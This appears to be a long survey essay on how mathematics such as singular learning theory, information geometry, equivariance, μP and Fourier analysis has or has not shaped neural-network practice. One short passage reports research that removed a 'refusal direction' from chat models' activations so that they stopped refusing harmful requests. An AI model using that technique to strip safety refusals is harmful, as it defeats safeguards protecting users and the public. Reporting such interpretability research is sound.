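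The same trick works in any network with ReLU layers, because multiplying one layer's weights by 10 and dividing the next layer's by 10 leaves the network's output unchanged. Dinh and colleagues proved that it can make the sharpest direction at almost any minimum arbitrarily sharp. They also proved that, in a network with one hidden layer, the region of low loss around any minimum has infinite volume, so by that measure all minima are equally flat. They accepted that the minima training finds in practice tend to be flatter when they generalise well, but argued that flatness means little unless the parametrisation is specified.

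The obvious fix is a measure that rescaling can't change. Adaptive sharpness, which Kwon and colleagues introduced in 2021, makes each disturbance proportional to the size of its weight. In the example, this multiplies each curvature by the square of its weight, giving w₁²w₂² + w₁²w₂² = 2 for both pairs. *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* instead builds a measure on the Fisher metric and proves that rescaling doesn't change it either.

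A repaired measure could still fail to predict generalisation. *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2023) tested adaptive sharpness on modern image and language networks, comparing only networks with the same architecture and training data. Across 56 transformers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the rank correlation between sharpness and test error was close to zero or negative. In several experiments, sharper networks even did better on data unlike their training data. Sharpness correlated mostly with training settings such as the learning rate, and those settings were associated with good generalisation in some experiments and bad generalisation in others. Tan and colleagues found the same confounder with persistent homology dimension.

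Other results are mixed. *Rényi Sharpness* (2025) reports a strong correlation for a measure based on how evenly curvature is spread across directions. *A simple connection from loss flatness to compressed neural representations* (2023) found no significant correlation for relative flatness, which rescaling doesn't change either. *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization* (Wen, Li and Ma, 2023) proved that flatness guarantees good generalisation in some two-layer ReLU networks. In others, some of the flattest solutions generalise badly, but training methods that favour flatness may still find ones that generalise well.

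*Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) took minima found by training on large datasets and measured their sharpness on smaller ones. They looked sharp there, but generalised better than the flat minima found by training on the smaller datasets.

Generalisation doesn't depend on how a network is parametrised, so it is reasonable to require the same of any measure of generalisation. But the requirement is weak, because quantities that don't measure generalisation also meet it, such as the probability that a network assigns to "cat" for one particular photograph.

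### Many networks on nearly the same path

The geometry has been more successful at describing training. In *The Training Process of Many Deep Networks Explores the Same Low-Dimensional Manifold*, Mao, Griniasty and colleagues (2023) trained networks on CIFAR-10 in 2,296 configurations. These differed in architecture (from simple fully connected networks to transformers), size, optimiser, learning rate, batch size, weight decay, data augmentation and random initialisation. They saved each network about 70 times during training, which gave 151,407 sets of predictions.

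With 50,000 images and ten classes, each set of predictions is a point in a space of 450,000 dimensions. Mao and colleagues measured the distance between every pair of points and looked for a few coordinates that reproduce those distances. Three coordinates accounted for 76% of what they call stress, and 50 accounted for 98%. On test images the figures were 63% and 95%. A smaller experiment on ImageNet, with 792 saved models, gave 84% and 96%.

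Stress measures how well the coordinates reproduce a table of distances, which is not the same as variance. The method lets some coordinates count negatively towards squared distance, as time does in relativity. The second of the three main coordinates for CIFAR-10 is one of these, so the networks don't lie in an ordinary three-dimensional space. Ten coordinates explained only about 56% for test images by a measure that adds up the errors in the distances themselves. Calling the set of predictions three-dimensional therefore makes it sound too simple, though it is still remarkably small for such a large space.

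Architecture influenced a network's path the most, followed by the optimiser and batch size. A large residual network followed nearly the same path as a small one but moved further along it with each update. Networks that had first learned random labels soon joined the usual path when training switched to the correct labels.

Mao and colleagues also drew the shortest path, or geodesic, from "ignorance", where every class has equal probability, to "truth", where each image's correct class has probability 1. The natural gradient would follow this path, but none of the networks came close to it. Along the geodesic all images improve at the same rate, whereas real networks probably learn easy images first and confusing ones last. If the same images are easy for different networks, this would also explain why their paths are so similar.

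The common path may reveal more about the data than about deep learning. In a follow-up, *An Analytical Characterization of Sloppiness in Neural Networks*, Mao, Griniasty and colleagues (2025) trained linear models, which have no hidden layers, on the same images. The linear models didn't fit the data perfectly, but they explored a similar set of predictions. For linear regression, the researchers could work out what makes the set low-dimensional:

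- a few patterns account for most of the variation in the inputs
- the initial weights are small compared with those needed to fit the data
- training takes a limited number of steps.

The 2023 experiments on artificial data also suggested that a shared starting point helps keep the number of dimensions low, because networks that start in the same place and learn the same answers can differ only to a limited extent. When every network started near ignorance, ten dimensions captured 87% of the stress, even though the inputs had no dominant patterns.

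Working with predictions was still useful, because weights from different architectures can't be compared, and weights from different random starts did not lie in a small common space. The Fisher metric contributed less. Mao's group used it to measure each network's progress towards the truth, but noted that training error would probably have led to similar conclusions. They used the Bhattacharyya distance, a simpler comparison of two distributions, for the main distances.

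*Deep Learning Training Dynamics are not Fisher Geodesics*, a November 2025 blog post about a small informal project, reaches a similar conclusion about geodesics. It describes a theory that different optimisers give similar results because all of them nearly follow Fisher geodesics. The mathematics requires very short training, a network that can represent the true distribution exactly, and enough width that the weights hardly affect the Fisher matrix during training. Real training violates all three assumptions, and the author reports that the prediction failed. The post includes no data, so it is weak evidence, but it agrees with the paths that Mao's group measured.

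### When the Fisher matrix has no inverse

Another basic problem for the smooth geometry is that the Fisher matrix can have no inverse, even in the network with two weights. If the output is w₁w₂ plus noise with variance 1, the matrix has w₂² and w₁² on its diagonal and w₁w₂ in the other two entries. Its determinant is w₂²w₁² − (w₁w₂)² = 0 for all weights. This happens because the rescaling that Dinh and colleagues used moves the weights along a curve such as w₁w₂ = 1 without changing the predictions.

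Deep networks have many such directions. Mao and colleagues (2025) note that symmetries between layers make many eigenvalues of the Fisher matrix exactly zero, and that many others are tiny. Optimisers avoid the problem with damping, but damping doesn't help a statistical theory that needs the matrix to be invertible.

Classical statistics mostly deals with regular models, in which different parameters give different distributions and the Fisher matrix has an inverse. Near the best parameters of a regular model, the loss is approximately quadratic. With enough data, the Bayesian posterior over the parameters is therefore approximately normal, with a width determined by the inverse Fisher matrix. This gives the standard complexity penalty, (d/2) log n for a model with d parameters and n examples. The penalty is wrong for a neural network because it also counts directions in parameter space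 that don't affect the network's output.

### The local learning coefficient

Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory, set out in a 2009 book, covers models that are not regular. It replaces the shape of the bowl with a question about volume: how quickly does the set of good parameters shrink as we demand a lower loss? Let V(ε) be the volume of parameters near a minimum whose loss is within ε of the minimum. Then, for small ε,

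V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (log 1/ε)^(m−1),

where c is a constant and m is a whole number, often 1. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, named the exponent λ at a particular minimum its local learning coefficient. The table gives three examples with two weights, both restricted to values between −1 and 1.

| Loss | Area within ε of the minimum | λ | Effect of making ε 16 times smaller |
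|---|---|---|---|
| w₁² + w₂² | proportional to ε | 1 | area becomes 16 times smaller |
| w₁² (w₂ has no effect) | proportional to ε^(1/2) | 1/2 | area becomes 4 times smaller |
| w₁²w₂⁴ | roughly proportional to ε^(1/4) | 1/4 | area becomes about 2 times smaller |

A regular model with d parameters has λ = d/2. Each direction that has no effect lowers λ by ½, and the last example shows that λ can fall further where flat directions cross. The two-weight network has one direction that matters and one that doesn't, so λ = ½, both at weights 1 and 1 and at weights 10 and 0.1. Lau and colleagues proved that no smooth, invertible change of variables can alter λ, so the objection to ordinary flatness doesn't apply to it.

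For more complicated losses, the theory needs algebraic geometry. Heisuke Hironaka's theorem on the resolution of singularities guarantees that there are new variables in which the loss is locally a product of powers, as in the last row. Finding these variables is so hard that theorists know λ exactly for only a few kinds of network. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) still gives only upper bounds for points where an earlier formula doesn't apply.

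In Bayesian learning, λ determines which solutions are favoured. The learner prefers regions with a low free energy, which is approximately

n · L + λ log n,

where L is the average loss on the n examples. Suppose one solution has a loss of 0.100 and λ = 50, while a simpler one has a loss of 0.101 and λ = 10. With 1,000 examples, their free energies are about 445 and 170, so the simpler solution wins. With a million examples they are about 100,691 and 101,138, and the more accurate one wins. A Bayesian learner can therefore switch abruptly from one solution to another as data accumulate. If two solutions have equal loss, it favours the one with the lower λ, as *Patterning* (2026) explains.

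The theory does not directly cover gradient descent. *Math for AI safety* (2026) notes that the theory is exact only for Bayesian learning. Researchers therefore have to test by experiment whether they can learn anything from λ about networks trained by gradient descent.

### Estimating the coefficient in trained networks

Lau and colleagues estimate λ by letting the weights wander around their trained values. Each step adds random noise, moves a little down the gradient and pulls the weights back towards where they started. The estimate is

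λ ≈ (n / log n) · (average loss while wandering − loss at the start).

With a million examples and an average rise of 0.01, this gives about 724. A network gets a low score if the disturbance causes only a small rise.

They checked the method on deep linear networks, which have several layers but no activation functions, because Miki Aoyagi had already worked out their true coefficients. The estimates were accurate for networks with up to 100 million weights. They also trained ResNet18, an image classifier, on CIFAR-10. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum all gave lower estimates and higher test accuracy. This is encouraging, but nobody knows the true coefficients for ResNet18. The training settings may also affect the estimate and the accuracy separately, as they seem to affect sharpness and accuracy.

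Researchers have since used the estimates to study how small transformers develop. Hoogland and colleagues found that changes in the estimate marked stages of training, including the point when a model learns to use information from earlier in its prompt. Wang and colleagues estimated λ for individual attention heads, the parts of a transformer that determine which tokens it draws information from, and used the estimates to distinguish heads with different roles. *Math for AI safety* describes the validation of this approach as preliminary, though researchers have already used related methods to pick out tens of thousands of candidate structures in a language model with a billion weights.

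In *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) studied larger models, using training checkpoints of several Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion weights. They rounded every weight to one of a fixed number of values, and recorded the fewest values that kept the loss from rising by more than 0.5. A high λ means that the region of good weights shrinks quickly as the tolerance falls, so a network with a high λ should need finer rounding. Networks with a higher λ did need finer rounding, and a straight line fitted the relationship with an R² of 0.98 (1 would be a perfect fit), although the fit left out some checkpoints.

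That fit is weaker evidence than it appears, because the estimate and the required precision both rose during training, and any two quantities that rise together will correlate across checkpoints. Comparing models with the same loss and amount of training would be a stronger test. Urdshals and colleagues acknowledge that the estimates depend on the sampling settings and probably differ from the true values.

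In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) tested whether the estimates contain anything beyond the Fisher matrix. They studied how Pythia-1B matches brackets, using 154 checkpoints and all 144 of the model's attention heads and larger processing blocks. They had already removed and altered these components to identify the 26 that account for most of the bracket matching.

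The usual sampling method moved weights by several times their typical size and changed the model's predictions, so it was not local. When Ji and colleagues kept the weights in a region where predictions barely changed, the Fisher matrix accounted for almost all of the estimate. At one typical setting, the correction for everything else was about 0.03%.

Local estimates did carry some information about what the components do. In the final model, ranking the 144 components by these estimates gave a similar order to ranking them by the effect of removing each one, with a rank correlation of 0.64. The correlation fell to 0.16 on brackets in natural text, where the researchers had not identified the responsible components. The far-ranging estimates tracked one development that no local measure tracked, in which the model learned to represent how far back the last unclosed bracket was. The usual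 method may therefore measure something useful other than the coefficient in the theory.

### Whether the experiments need the theory

*SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, a forum post, makes a similar but more general criticism. The critic accepts that the theory is exact for a fixed network as the amount of data goes to infinity. But a network with many weights may need an absurd amount of data to get close to that limit, in the worst case growing exponentially with the number of weights.

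A tiny change to the loss can also destroy exact flatness. Suppose the true loss is w₁² + 0.000001 w₂² instead of w₁². Because w₂ now has a slight effect, λ is 1 instead of ½. But if the weights lie between −1 and 1 and the tolerance is 0.01, the area still behaves almost exactly as if w₂ had no effect, so ½ describes it better in practice than the theory's value of 1. Small imperfections like this are common in real networks.

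The critic gives two cases where the theory's predictions fail. The first is clock arithmetic, where the free energy is correctly predicted by a different theory that treats the neurons as random draws from a common distribution. The main term of the free energy comes from the large number of neurons, not from any singularity. The second is splitting a weight matrix into two smaller ones. The matrices in real networks have many small but nonzero singular values, and treating these as zero so that the theory applies gives the wrong growth rate for the free energy.

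On this view, the useful experiments belong to thermodynamics. They measure how a network's loss responds to noise, much as a physicist measures how a material responds to heat, and this doesn't require singularities. The critic thinks highly of the experiments and co-wrote a paper on one that used the same estimator to distinguish networks that memorise from networks that generalise. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) lends some support to this view by estimating the volume of similar networks around a trained one directly, from a small number of samples and without the algebraic geometry.

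The best defence of the theory is that it supplied both the estimator and a way to check it. Without the theory, researchers could watch the estimate change during training but would have little idea what it should be. Lau's group derived their formula from Watanabe's work, and the deep linear networks show that it can recover the right answer with 100 million weights, so high dimension alone doesn't make it fail. Urdshals and colleagues add a theorem linking λ to the length of the shortest description of the data, which gives a reason to expect the relationship with compression that they found.

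This answers only part of the criticism. Deep linear networks can have exactly flat directions by design, so they don't show what happens when directions are only nearly flat. Varying the sampling temperature, which controls how far the loss may rise as the weights move, tests this directly. If the theory applies, the estimate should settle at λ as the temperature falls. It did not settle in Pythia-1B, where Ji and colleagues found that lowering the temperature a hundredfold raised the Fisher part of the estimate about sixteenfold. This happened because the model has directions of every degree of flatness, with no clear gap between those that matter and those that don't. The result comes from one model on one artificial task, but it is what the critic would expect.

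## Mathematics that did change practice

Other mathematics has changed how people build, train or study neural networks, so we can compare the four formalisms with it. The cases here are the theory of symmetry, the study of infinitely wide networks, two ways of identifying mechanisms in small trained networks, and ordinary linear algebra. They are all known successes, so we can't use them to estimate how often abstract mathematics turns out to be useful.

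### Symmetry and the weights it removes

Equivariance means that transforming a network's input transforms its output in the same way. For instance, rotating a water molecule should rotate the forces the network predicts on its atoms but leave the predicted energy unchanged. The special case in which the output stays the same is called invariance.

Rotations form a group, which means we can combine any two and undo any one. A representation of a group turns each transformation into a matrix. The Gradient explains that every linear equivariant map breaks down into maps between basic blocks called irreducible representations. For rotations in three dimensions, these blocks have sizes 1, 3, 5, 7 and so on. An energy is a block of size 1, and a force is a block of size 3.

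This leaves a layer with few free weights. A linear map from one vector to another normally has nine weights, but an equivariant one has a single weight because it can only rescale the vector. An equivariant linear map also can't turn a vector into a block of five. Networks overcome this limit by multiplying blocks. The nine products of two vectors' components split into a block of one (the dot product), a block of three (the cross product) and a block of five.

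Convolutional networks were the first big success. A layer that connects every pixel of a 28-by-28 picture to every pixel of another needs 614,656 weights, while a convolutional layer with a 3-by-3 window needs nine. A convolutional network should also need fewer examples, since it doesn't have to learn separately what a cat looks like in each corner. These networks dominated image recognition for most of the 2010s, but their advantage shrank as datasets grew. In 2020 Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues at Google trained transformers with very little translation symmetry built in. With about a million training images, the transformers did slightly worse than comparable convolutional networks, and with 300 million they did slightly better.

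### Atoms, proteins and the question of scale

Interatomic potentials estimate the energy of a group of atoms and the forces on them. Batzner, Musaelian and colleagues (2022) introduced NequIP, an equivariant potential, in *E(3)-equivariant graph neural networks for data-efficient and accurate interatomic potentials*. According to *Accelerated Lignocellulosic Molecule Adsorption Structure Determination*, NequIP did far better than its rivals with equivariance, but about as well as them when its equivariance was removed. In one case it matched an older network after training on 100 examples instead of 1,303. *Machine learning and data-driven methods in computational surface and interface science* puts the reduction in data at up to a factor of 1,000.

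*Six Open Questions in Machine-Learned Interatomic Potential Foundation Models* (Creed, Rein and colleagues, 2026) describes general-purpose potentials, many of them equivariant, as widely adopted. It also warns that the efficiency gain from equivariance often disappears when researchers account for the extra parameters it adds.

The best-known departure from equivariance is AlphaFold 3, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the structures of proteins and other molecules (Abramson, Adler and colleagues, 2024, *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3*). AlphaFold 2 attached a local frame of reference to each amino acid. AlphaFold 3 instead works on raw atomic coordinates (*Comprehensive evaluation of artificial intelligence-empowered approaches for protein–aptamer complex prediction*) and learns the symmetry from randomly rotated copies of its training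 data. DeepMind changed much else at the same time, partly to handle DNA and drug molecules, so comparing the two systems doesn't isolate the effect of removing equivariance. But AlphaFold 3 showed that a leading system could do without built-in rotational symmetry.

Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024), in *Does equivariance matter at scale?*, ran a more controlled test. They trained ordinary and equivariant transformers to predict the motion of colliding rigid objects, with budgets from 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations. The best achievable losses for a budget C were

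1.03 / C^0.268 (ordinary) and 0.14 / C^0.236 (equivariant).

The equivariant network's loss was about half the ordinary network's throughout. If extrapolated, the curves would cross near 10²⁷ operations, but the exponents are too uncertain to extrapolate that far. The equivariant network's lead was larger when data was scarce, though the ordinary network caught up when it trained for thousands of passes on randomly transformed copies of the data. Brehmer and colleagues counted idealised operations, and actual training times for the same count could differ by a factor of ten, so an engineer who pays for computing by the hour might choose differently.

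Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, found an advantage that grows with scale. They trained four kinds of network on up to 34 million molecules and measured how fast the loss fell with compute.

| Network | Rotational symmetry | Exponent | Fall in loss from ten times the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain message passing | None | 0.142 | 28% |
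| EGNN | Equivariant vectors | 0.173 | 33% |
| GemNet-OC | Invariant distances and angles | 0.255 | 44% |
| eSEN | Equivariant blocks of five or more numbers | 0.403 | 60% |

Adding randomly rotated copies to the plain network's training data did not improve its exponent. However, the networks differ in more than symmetry. The plain network was also a weak baseline, because transformers, the obvious alternative, were unstable in these experiments. In addition, each model had to fit on one graphics processor.

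Results from 2026 mostly favour learning the symmetry when data are plentiful. Bigi, Pegolo and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing the limits of unconstrained machine-learned interatomic potentials*, trained PET, a network with 730 million parameters and no built-in rotational symmetry. It scored 0.924 on a benchmark for discovering stable materials, against 0.925 for eSEN. Kreiman, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Discover Molecular Structure Without Physical Priors*, found that even a plain transformer with a billion parameters was competitive with a physics-based network trained with the same compute.

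In *A recipe for scalable attention-based MLIPs*, Qu, Wood and colleagues (2026) removed the angle and distance information they had added to a transformer's attention. The force error rose from 6.88 to 7.55 with 4 million training examples, but only from 5.10 to 5.23 with 102 million. In the larger case, the energy error fell slightly and the network ran 3.6 times as fast. Neither version was equivariant, so this tests the value of added geometric information more than that of built-in symmetry.

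Bigi and colleagues also estimated which symmetries a network can learn from transformed copies. They assumed that an atom has to move about 0.1 ångström before the energy changes much. An atom 4 ångströms from the centre can sit anywhere on a sphere, so covering the rotations takes about

4π · 4² / 0.1² ≈ 20,000 copies.

Mirror-like inversion needs only two copies, but reordering 30 neighbouring atoms would need 30!, or about 10³², which is infeasible. This fits practice, since nearly all of these models build in the reordering symmetry and only some build in rotations.

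Exact symmetry can also require a lot of computation. Abbott, Pegolo and colleagues (2026) note in *Unconstrained learning of equivariant atomistic properties* that the computation needed to multiply blocks in the straightforward way grows with the sixth power of the largest block's order, so doubling the order takes 64 times as much. Designers therefore leave out the large blocks. When Abbott and colleagues did this to MACE, a successor to NequIP, the model could fit complicated angular patterns in one gold crystal, but its predictions for new crystals were often no better than guessing zero. PET matched or beat existing models on properties such as molecular dipoles and electron density, and ran faster.

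Learned symmetry, however, is only approximate. In *Reference-free certification of machine-learning interatomic potentials* (2026), networks with built-in equivariance scored above 0.98 on a strict equivariance test, while those that learned it scored close to 0. Abbott and colleagues found that the errors hardly affected most physical predictions, but Bigi and colleagues found an exception. A tiny imbalance in PET's predictions for titanium pushed an unstable cubic crystal into a different shape, whereas an equivariant model would have left it unchanged. *Efficient Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* (2026) points out that training on more rotated copies reduces such errors slowly, because the error from random rotations falls only as the inverse square root of their number.

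Building rotational symmetry into a network is clearly worthwhile when data are scarce, and may or may not be when data are plentiful. Group theory remains useful in both cases, because engineers who leave rotations out of the architecture still rotate the training data. Bigi and colleagues also averaged PET's benchmark predictions over a grid of rotations.

### Two limits of infinitely wide networks

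Arthur Jacot, Franck Gabriel and Clément Hongler introduced the neural tangent kernel in 2018. For a network f with weights w, it is

K(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′),

where the gradients are with respect to the weights. It measures how much a training step on x′ changes the output for x. With a squared loss, one small step changes the output by

−η · Σ K(x, xᵢ) (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ),

summed over the training examples. Normally K changes during training. Jacot and colleagues proved that, if the layers become infinitely wide under a particular scaling of the weights, K stays fixed. Training then becomes a linear problem that mathematicians can solve exactly, and they used it to prove that very wide networks can fit their training data perfectly.

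K stays fixed because the activations inside the network hardly change, so the network learns no new features. In 2019 Sanjeev Arora and colleagues computed the exact kernel for a convolutional network and reached 77% accuracy on CIFAR-10, about six points below the corresponding finite network. The gap is much larger on tasks that depend mainly on learned features. Greg Yang and Edward Hu showed in 2020 that word vectors, which are meant to place related words near each other, would keep their random starting values in this limit.

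Yang and Hu then looked for a different limit, in which every layer keeps learning, and derived the maximal-update parametrisation, or μP. Its rule for a hidden layer follows from a short calculation. Suppose a unit has n inputs of size about 1. Its random initial weights partly cancel, so weights of size 1/√n give a total of about 1. Training updates don't cancel in this way, because they all push the total in the same direction. Adam changes each weight by roughly the learning rate η, so the total changes by about nη. If the width rises from 256 to 4,096 and η stays the same, each step moves the unit's total 16 times as far. To prevent this, μP uses

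η(n) = η_base · n_base / n.

A learning rate of 0.001 at width 256 becomes 0.0000625 at width 4,096. Input and output layers have their own rules.

This implies, usefully for engineers, that the best settings for a narrow network, rescaled this way, should also be the best for a wide one. In the main test, published in 2022, Yang, Hu and colleagues tuned a model with 13 million parameters, transferred its settings to BERT-large, a language model with 350 million, and beat the published results for BERT-large. They also transferred settings from 40 million parameters to 6.7 billion and beat the published results for the GPT-3 model of that size. Tuning took 7% as much compute as the final training run. Without transfer, even a handful of full-size trials would have taken several times as much compute as that run.

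The chip company Cerebras used μP for a family of open language models in 2023. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh used it for their molecular networks. They tested settings at about a million parameters, then divided the learning rate as the networks got wider. They kept depth and batch size fixed, which avoids the rule's main gap, since the original theory covers width but not depth. Researchers have had to extend it to depth, most recently with CompleteP in 2025.

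Katie Everett and colleagues at Google DeepMind showed in 2024 that other parametrisations also allow hyperparameter transfer if each layer has the right learning rate, and one of these did better than μP. Their result suggests that μP is not the only correct choice, but it supports the kind of calculation used to derive μP.

### Reading an algorithm from the weights

For the clock arithmetic task, where persistent homology found a loop, Fourier analysis revealed an algorithm. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues examined a small transformer that had learned addition modulo 113. It represents each number as an angle on several circles, adds the angles, and scores every possible answer c by

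Σ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p),

where p is the modulus and the sum runs over a few frequencies k.

On a 12-hour clock, 7 + 8 = 3. At frequency k = 1, the correct answer scores cos 0° = 1, but its neighbour, 4, scores almost as high, at cos 30° = 0.87. At k = 5, the correct answer still scores 1, but 4 scores −0.87. Adding the scores from both frequencies gives 2 for the correct answer and at most 1 for any other. This larger gap is why the network needs several circles.

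Nanda and colleagues tested the account by removing frequencies. The network's performance was destroyed when they removed the few frequencies it used, but was unharmed when they removed the rest. They also found that performance using only the important frequencies began improving well before accuracy on new sums did, whereas the topological loop lagged behind accuracy. This showed that the algorithm was forming gradually before the network appeared to generalise.

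As The Gradient points out, the waves in this analysis are group representations, because addition on a clock is a group of rotations. Bilal Chughtai and colleagues therefore predicted that networks trained on other groups, such as the ways of shuffling five objects, would use those groups' irreducible representations. In 2023 they reported that the networks did.

Other researchers disputed the details. Ziqian Zhong and colleagues found that some networks trained on modular addition use a different procedure, the pizza algorithm, which averages the two points on the circle instead of adding their angles. Dashiell Stander and colleagues found that networks trained on shuffles had circuits based on cosets, which are equal-sized pieces of a group, rather than the representations Chughtai and colleagues had seen.

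In 2024 Wilson Wu and colleagues made the dispute much easier to judge by turning explanations into proofs. A good explanation of a network should let someone prove that it is accurate with less work than checking every input. Their explanation combined parts of both accounts. With it, they could guarantee at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks they trained on shuffles of five objects, and the method was three times as fast as checking every input. They could not get a useful guarantee from either earlier explanation alone. In 2025 Gavin McCracken and colleagues argued that the clock and pizza procedures are versions of one more abstract algorithm.

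These analyses have mostly helped interpretability researchers, who use modular addition to test their methods. There is some evidence that the mechanism matters outside toy networks. In 2025, Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark found that three language models with 6 to 8 billion parameters represent numbers on a helix and add them by a procedure like the clock.

### A fractal predicted in advance

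Computational mechanics is a theory of how much an observer needs to remember to predict a sequence. Suppose a source has two hidden states. State A produces heads 90% of the time, and state B produces heads 50% of the time. An observer who initially considers A and B equally likely and then sees heads should raise the probability of A from 0.5 to 0.45/0.70 = 0.64. The observer's belief state is the pair of probabilities assigned to A and B, now 0.64 and 0.36.

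If a source has three hidden states, every belief about which state it is in is a point in a triangle. If the source keeps switching between states, each new token maps the triangle to a smaller, distorted copy inside itself. Repeating this for long sequences can produce a fractal, which anyone who knows the source can draw before training a network.

In 2024 Adam Shai and colleagues trained a small transformer on such a source and looked for a linear map from its activations to the belief states. They found the predicted fractal, which became clearer during training, even though the transformer's only task was to predict the next token. In a second source, some belief states imply the same probabilities for the next token but different probabilities for later tokens. The activations distinguished these states too, although the researchers had to combine several layers to see it.

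Nobody knows the hidden source behind ordinary text, so nobody can draw the corresponding shape for a large language model. Shai's group and others are extending the theory, but so far engineers have learned little from it about the models they deploy.

### Directions, circuits and curves

Olah's preferred alternative to topology uses only vectors and dot products. If a concept corresponds to a direction v of length 1, then v · a measures how strongly it is present in the activations a, and subtracting (v · a)v from a removes it. For example, with v = (0.6, 0.8) and a = (2, 4), the concept has strength 4.4, and removing it leaves (−0.64, 0.48), whose dot product with v is 0.

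This predicts that changing one direction should change one behaviour. Andy Arditi and colleagues tested it in 2024 on 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. They subtracted the models' average activations for harmless requests from those for harmful ones. Removing the resulting direction made the models stop refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones.

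Circuits connect such features into a calculation. In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku names the capital of the state that contains Dallas. They found features for Texas in the steps between the question and the answer. When they replaced these with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento" instead of "Austin". They reported that their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

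Simple versions of the idea are the most widely used. A linear probe is a single learned direction that detects a concept. Google DeepMind reported in 2026 that it had used research on probes to deploy misuse detectors for Gemini. Sparse autoencoders are more elaborate but have a weaker record. DeepMind's interpretability team found in 2025 that they were worse than ordinary linear probes at detecting harmful intent.

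Language models represent some features as circles or other curves rather than single directions. Joshua Engels and colleagues found that language models arrange the days of the week and the months of the year in circles, and that changing a day's position on the circle changes the answers to questions such as what day comes two days after Monday. In October 2025, Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic described how Claude 3.5 Haiku determines when to start a new line in text of fixed width. The model represents the number of characters already on the line as a position on a curve, and attention heads rotate this curve to compare the count with the line's width.

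The researchers found these curves with mostly linear methods. Persistent homology can detect a circle, but the models use exact positions along the curve, which topology ignores. The curves show that not every concept is one direction, though each curve still lies in a space of only a few dimensions, where linear algebra works well.

### Calculations that could have failed

In each of these successes, someone could calculate a specific result and then check it. Wu's proofs, Shai's fractal and the transfer to a 6.7-billion-parameter model could all have failed. Even the neural tangent kernel was specific enough for researchers to discover where it goes wrong. Singular learning theory partly belongs in this group, since researchers could check the number it gave for deep linear networks.

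The usefulness of the mathematics depended surprisingly little on how difficult or new it was. μP and the neural tangent kernel both describe infinitely wide networks, but μP, the more useful of the two, comes down to counting how many updates add up. Fourier analysis and group representations are much older than neural networks. They worked because clock arithmetic and molecules have the symmetries that the theory assumes, and those symmetries determine what a network should compute.

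## Who uses these formalisms, and what low use shows

Engineers can adopt new mathematics quickly when it clearly helps them train models. Cerebras used μP about a year after the method's main test, and Muon went from its first small experiments to training Kimi K2 in about the same time. Nothing similar has happened with topology, sheaves or category theory. This may be because they have little to offer, or because few people have given them a fair try.

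The best sign of a formalism's value would be that people outside the group that introduced it use its results. Citations are easier to count, but they may all come from a small community of researchers who cite one another.

### Papers, workshops and software

Nobody knows how many papers apply topology to data, let alone to neural networks. OpenAlex, a free index of research, counted 23,900 works in 2025 on its *Topological and Geometric Data Analysis* page. Scinapse counts 2,563 on its *Topological data analysis* page. The OpenAlex figure includes shape analysis as well as persistent homology, and neither index counts work on neural networks separately.

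*DONUT* (Database of Original & Non-Theoretical Uses of Topology), a hand-picked collection, gives a better idea of where people use topology. Giunti, Lazovskis and Rieck (2022) maintain the database, which contains 550 documents that apply topological data analysis to other fields. Of these, 104 have the tag "medicine", 53 "machine learning", 45 "biology" and only 9 "neural network". A few more papers on networks appear under other tags, but most of the documents are clearly about something else. The database isn't exhaustive, and its makers are advocates of topological data analysis. *DONUT* (2023), an account of how the database came about, recommends using it to promote the field and write grant applications.

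Bruno Gavranović, who works at Symbolica, has kept a reading list on category theory and machine learning since 2020. The copy at Ecosyste.ms' *category_theory_machine_learning* has about 140 entries, including theses and blog posts. More than a quarter are about probability or Bayesian inference, and at least seven are about sheaves. The list has 1,409 stars on GitHub, which suggests that many more people are curious about the subject than write about it, though starring a page takes only one click.

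No comparable count seems to exist for sheaf networks or information geometry. Citations would be a poor measure of how widely information geometry is used, because an engineer can train a model with Shampoo or Muon without having heard of the Fisher matrix.

Topologists and machine learning researchers had little contact in 2014, when Zhu (2014) joked in *An Approach to Bridge Topology and Machine Learning* that their social network had β₀ = 2, meaning two separate pieces. Topologists have since organised workshops at ICML, which dblp's *Annual Workshop on Topology, Algebra, and Geometry in Machine Learning (TAG-ML)* lists for 2022 and 2023. They have also started their own conference, which accepted 35 works, according to Bernardez Gil, Black and colleagues (2026) in *1st Conference on Topology, Algebra, and Geometry in Data Science (TAG-DS 2025)*. The machine learning conference ICLR (2026)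 accepted 5,357 papers. Topologists also publish at ICLR, so their share of the field is larger than these numbers suggest, but it is still small.

Entrants to an annual challenge have worked with models they did not invent. *Topological Deep Learning Challenge 2026* (Bernárdez, Telyatnikov and colleagues, 2026) asked them to reimplement published networks and received 68 valid submissions from 34 teams. *Topological Deep Learning Challenge 2025* received 44, though it asked for datasets and tools instead of models. About ten of the 68 were sheaf networks, and one was the version from Hernandez Caralt's group that learns no maps. But the organisers offered cash prizes, internships and co-authorship of the paper, so the challenge doesn't show which networks people would choose for their own problems.

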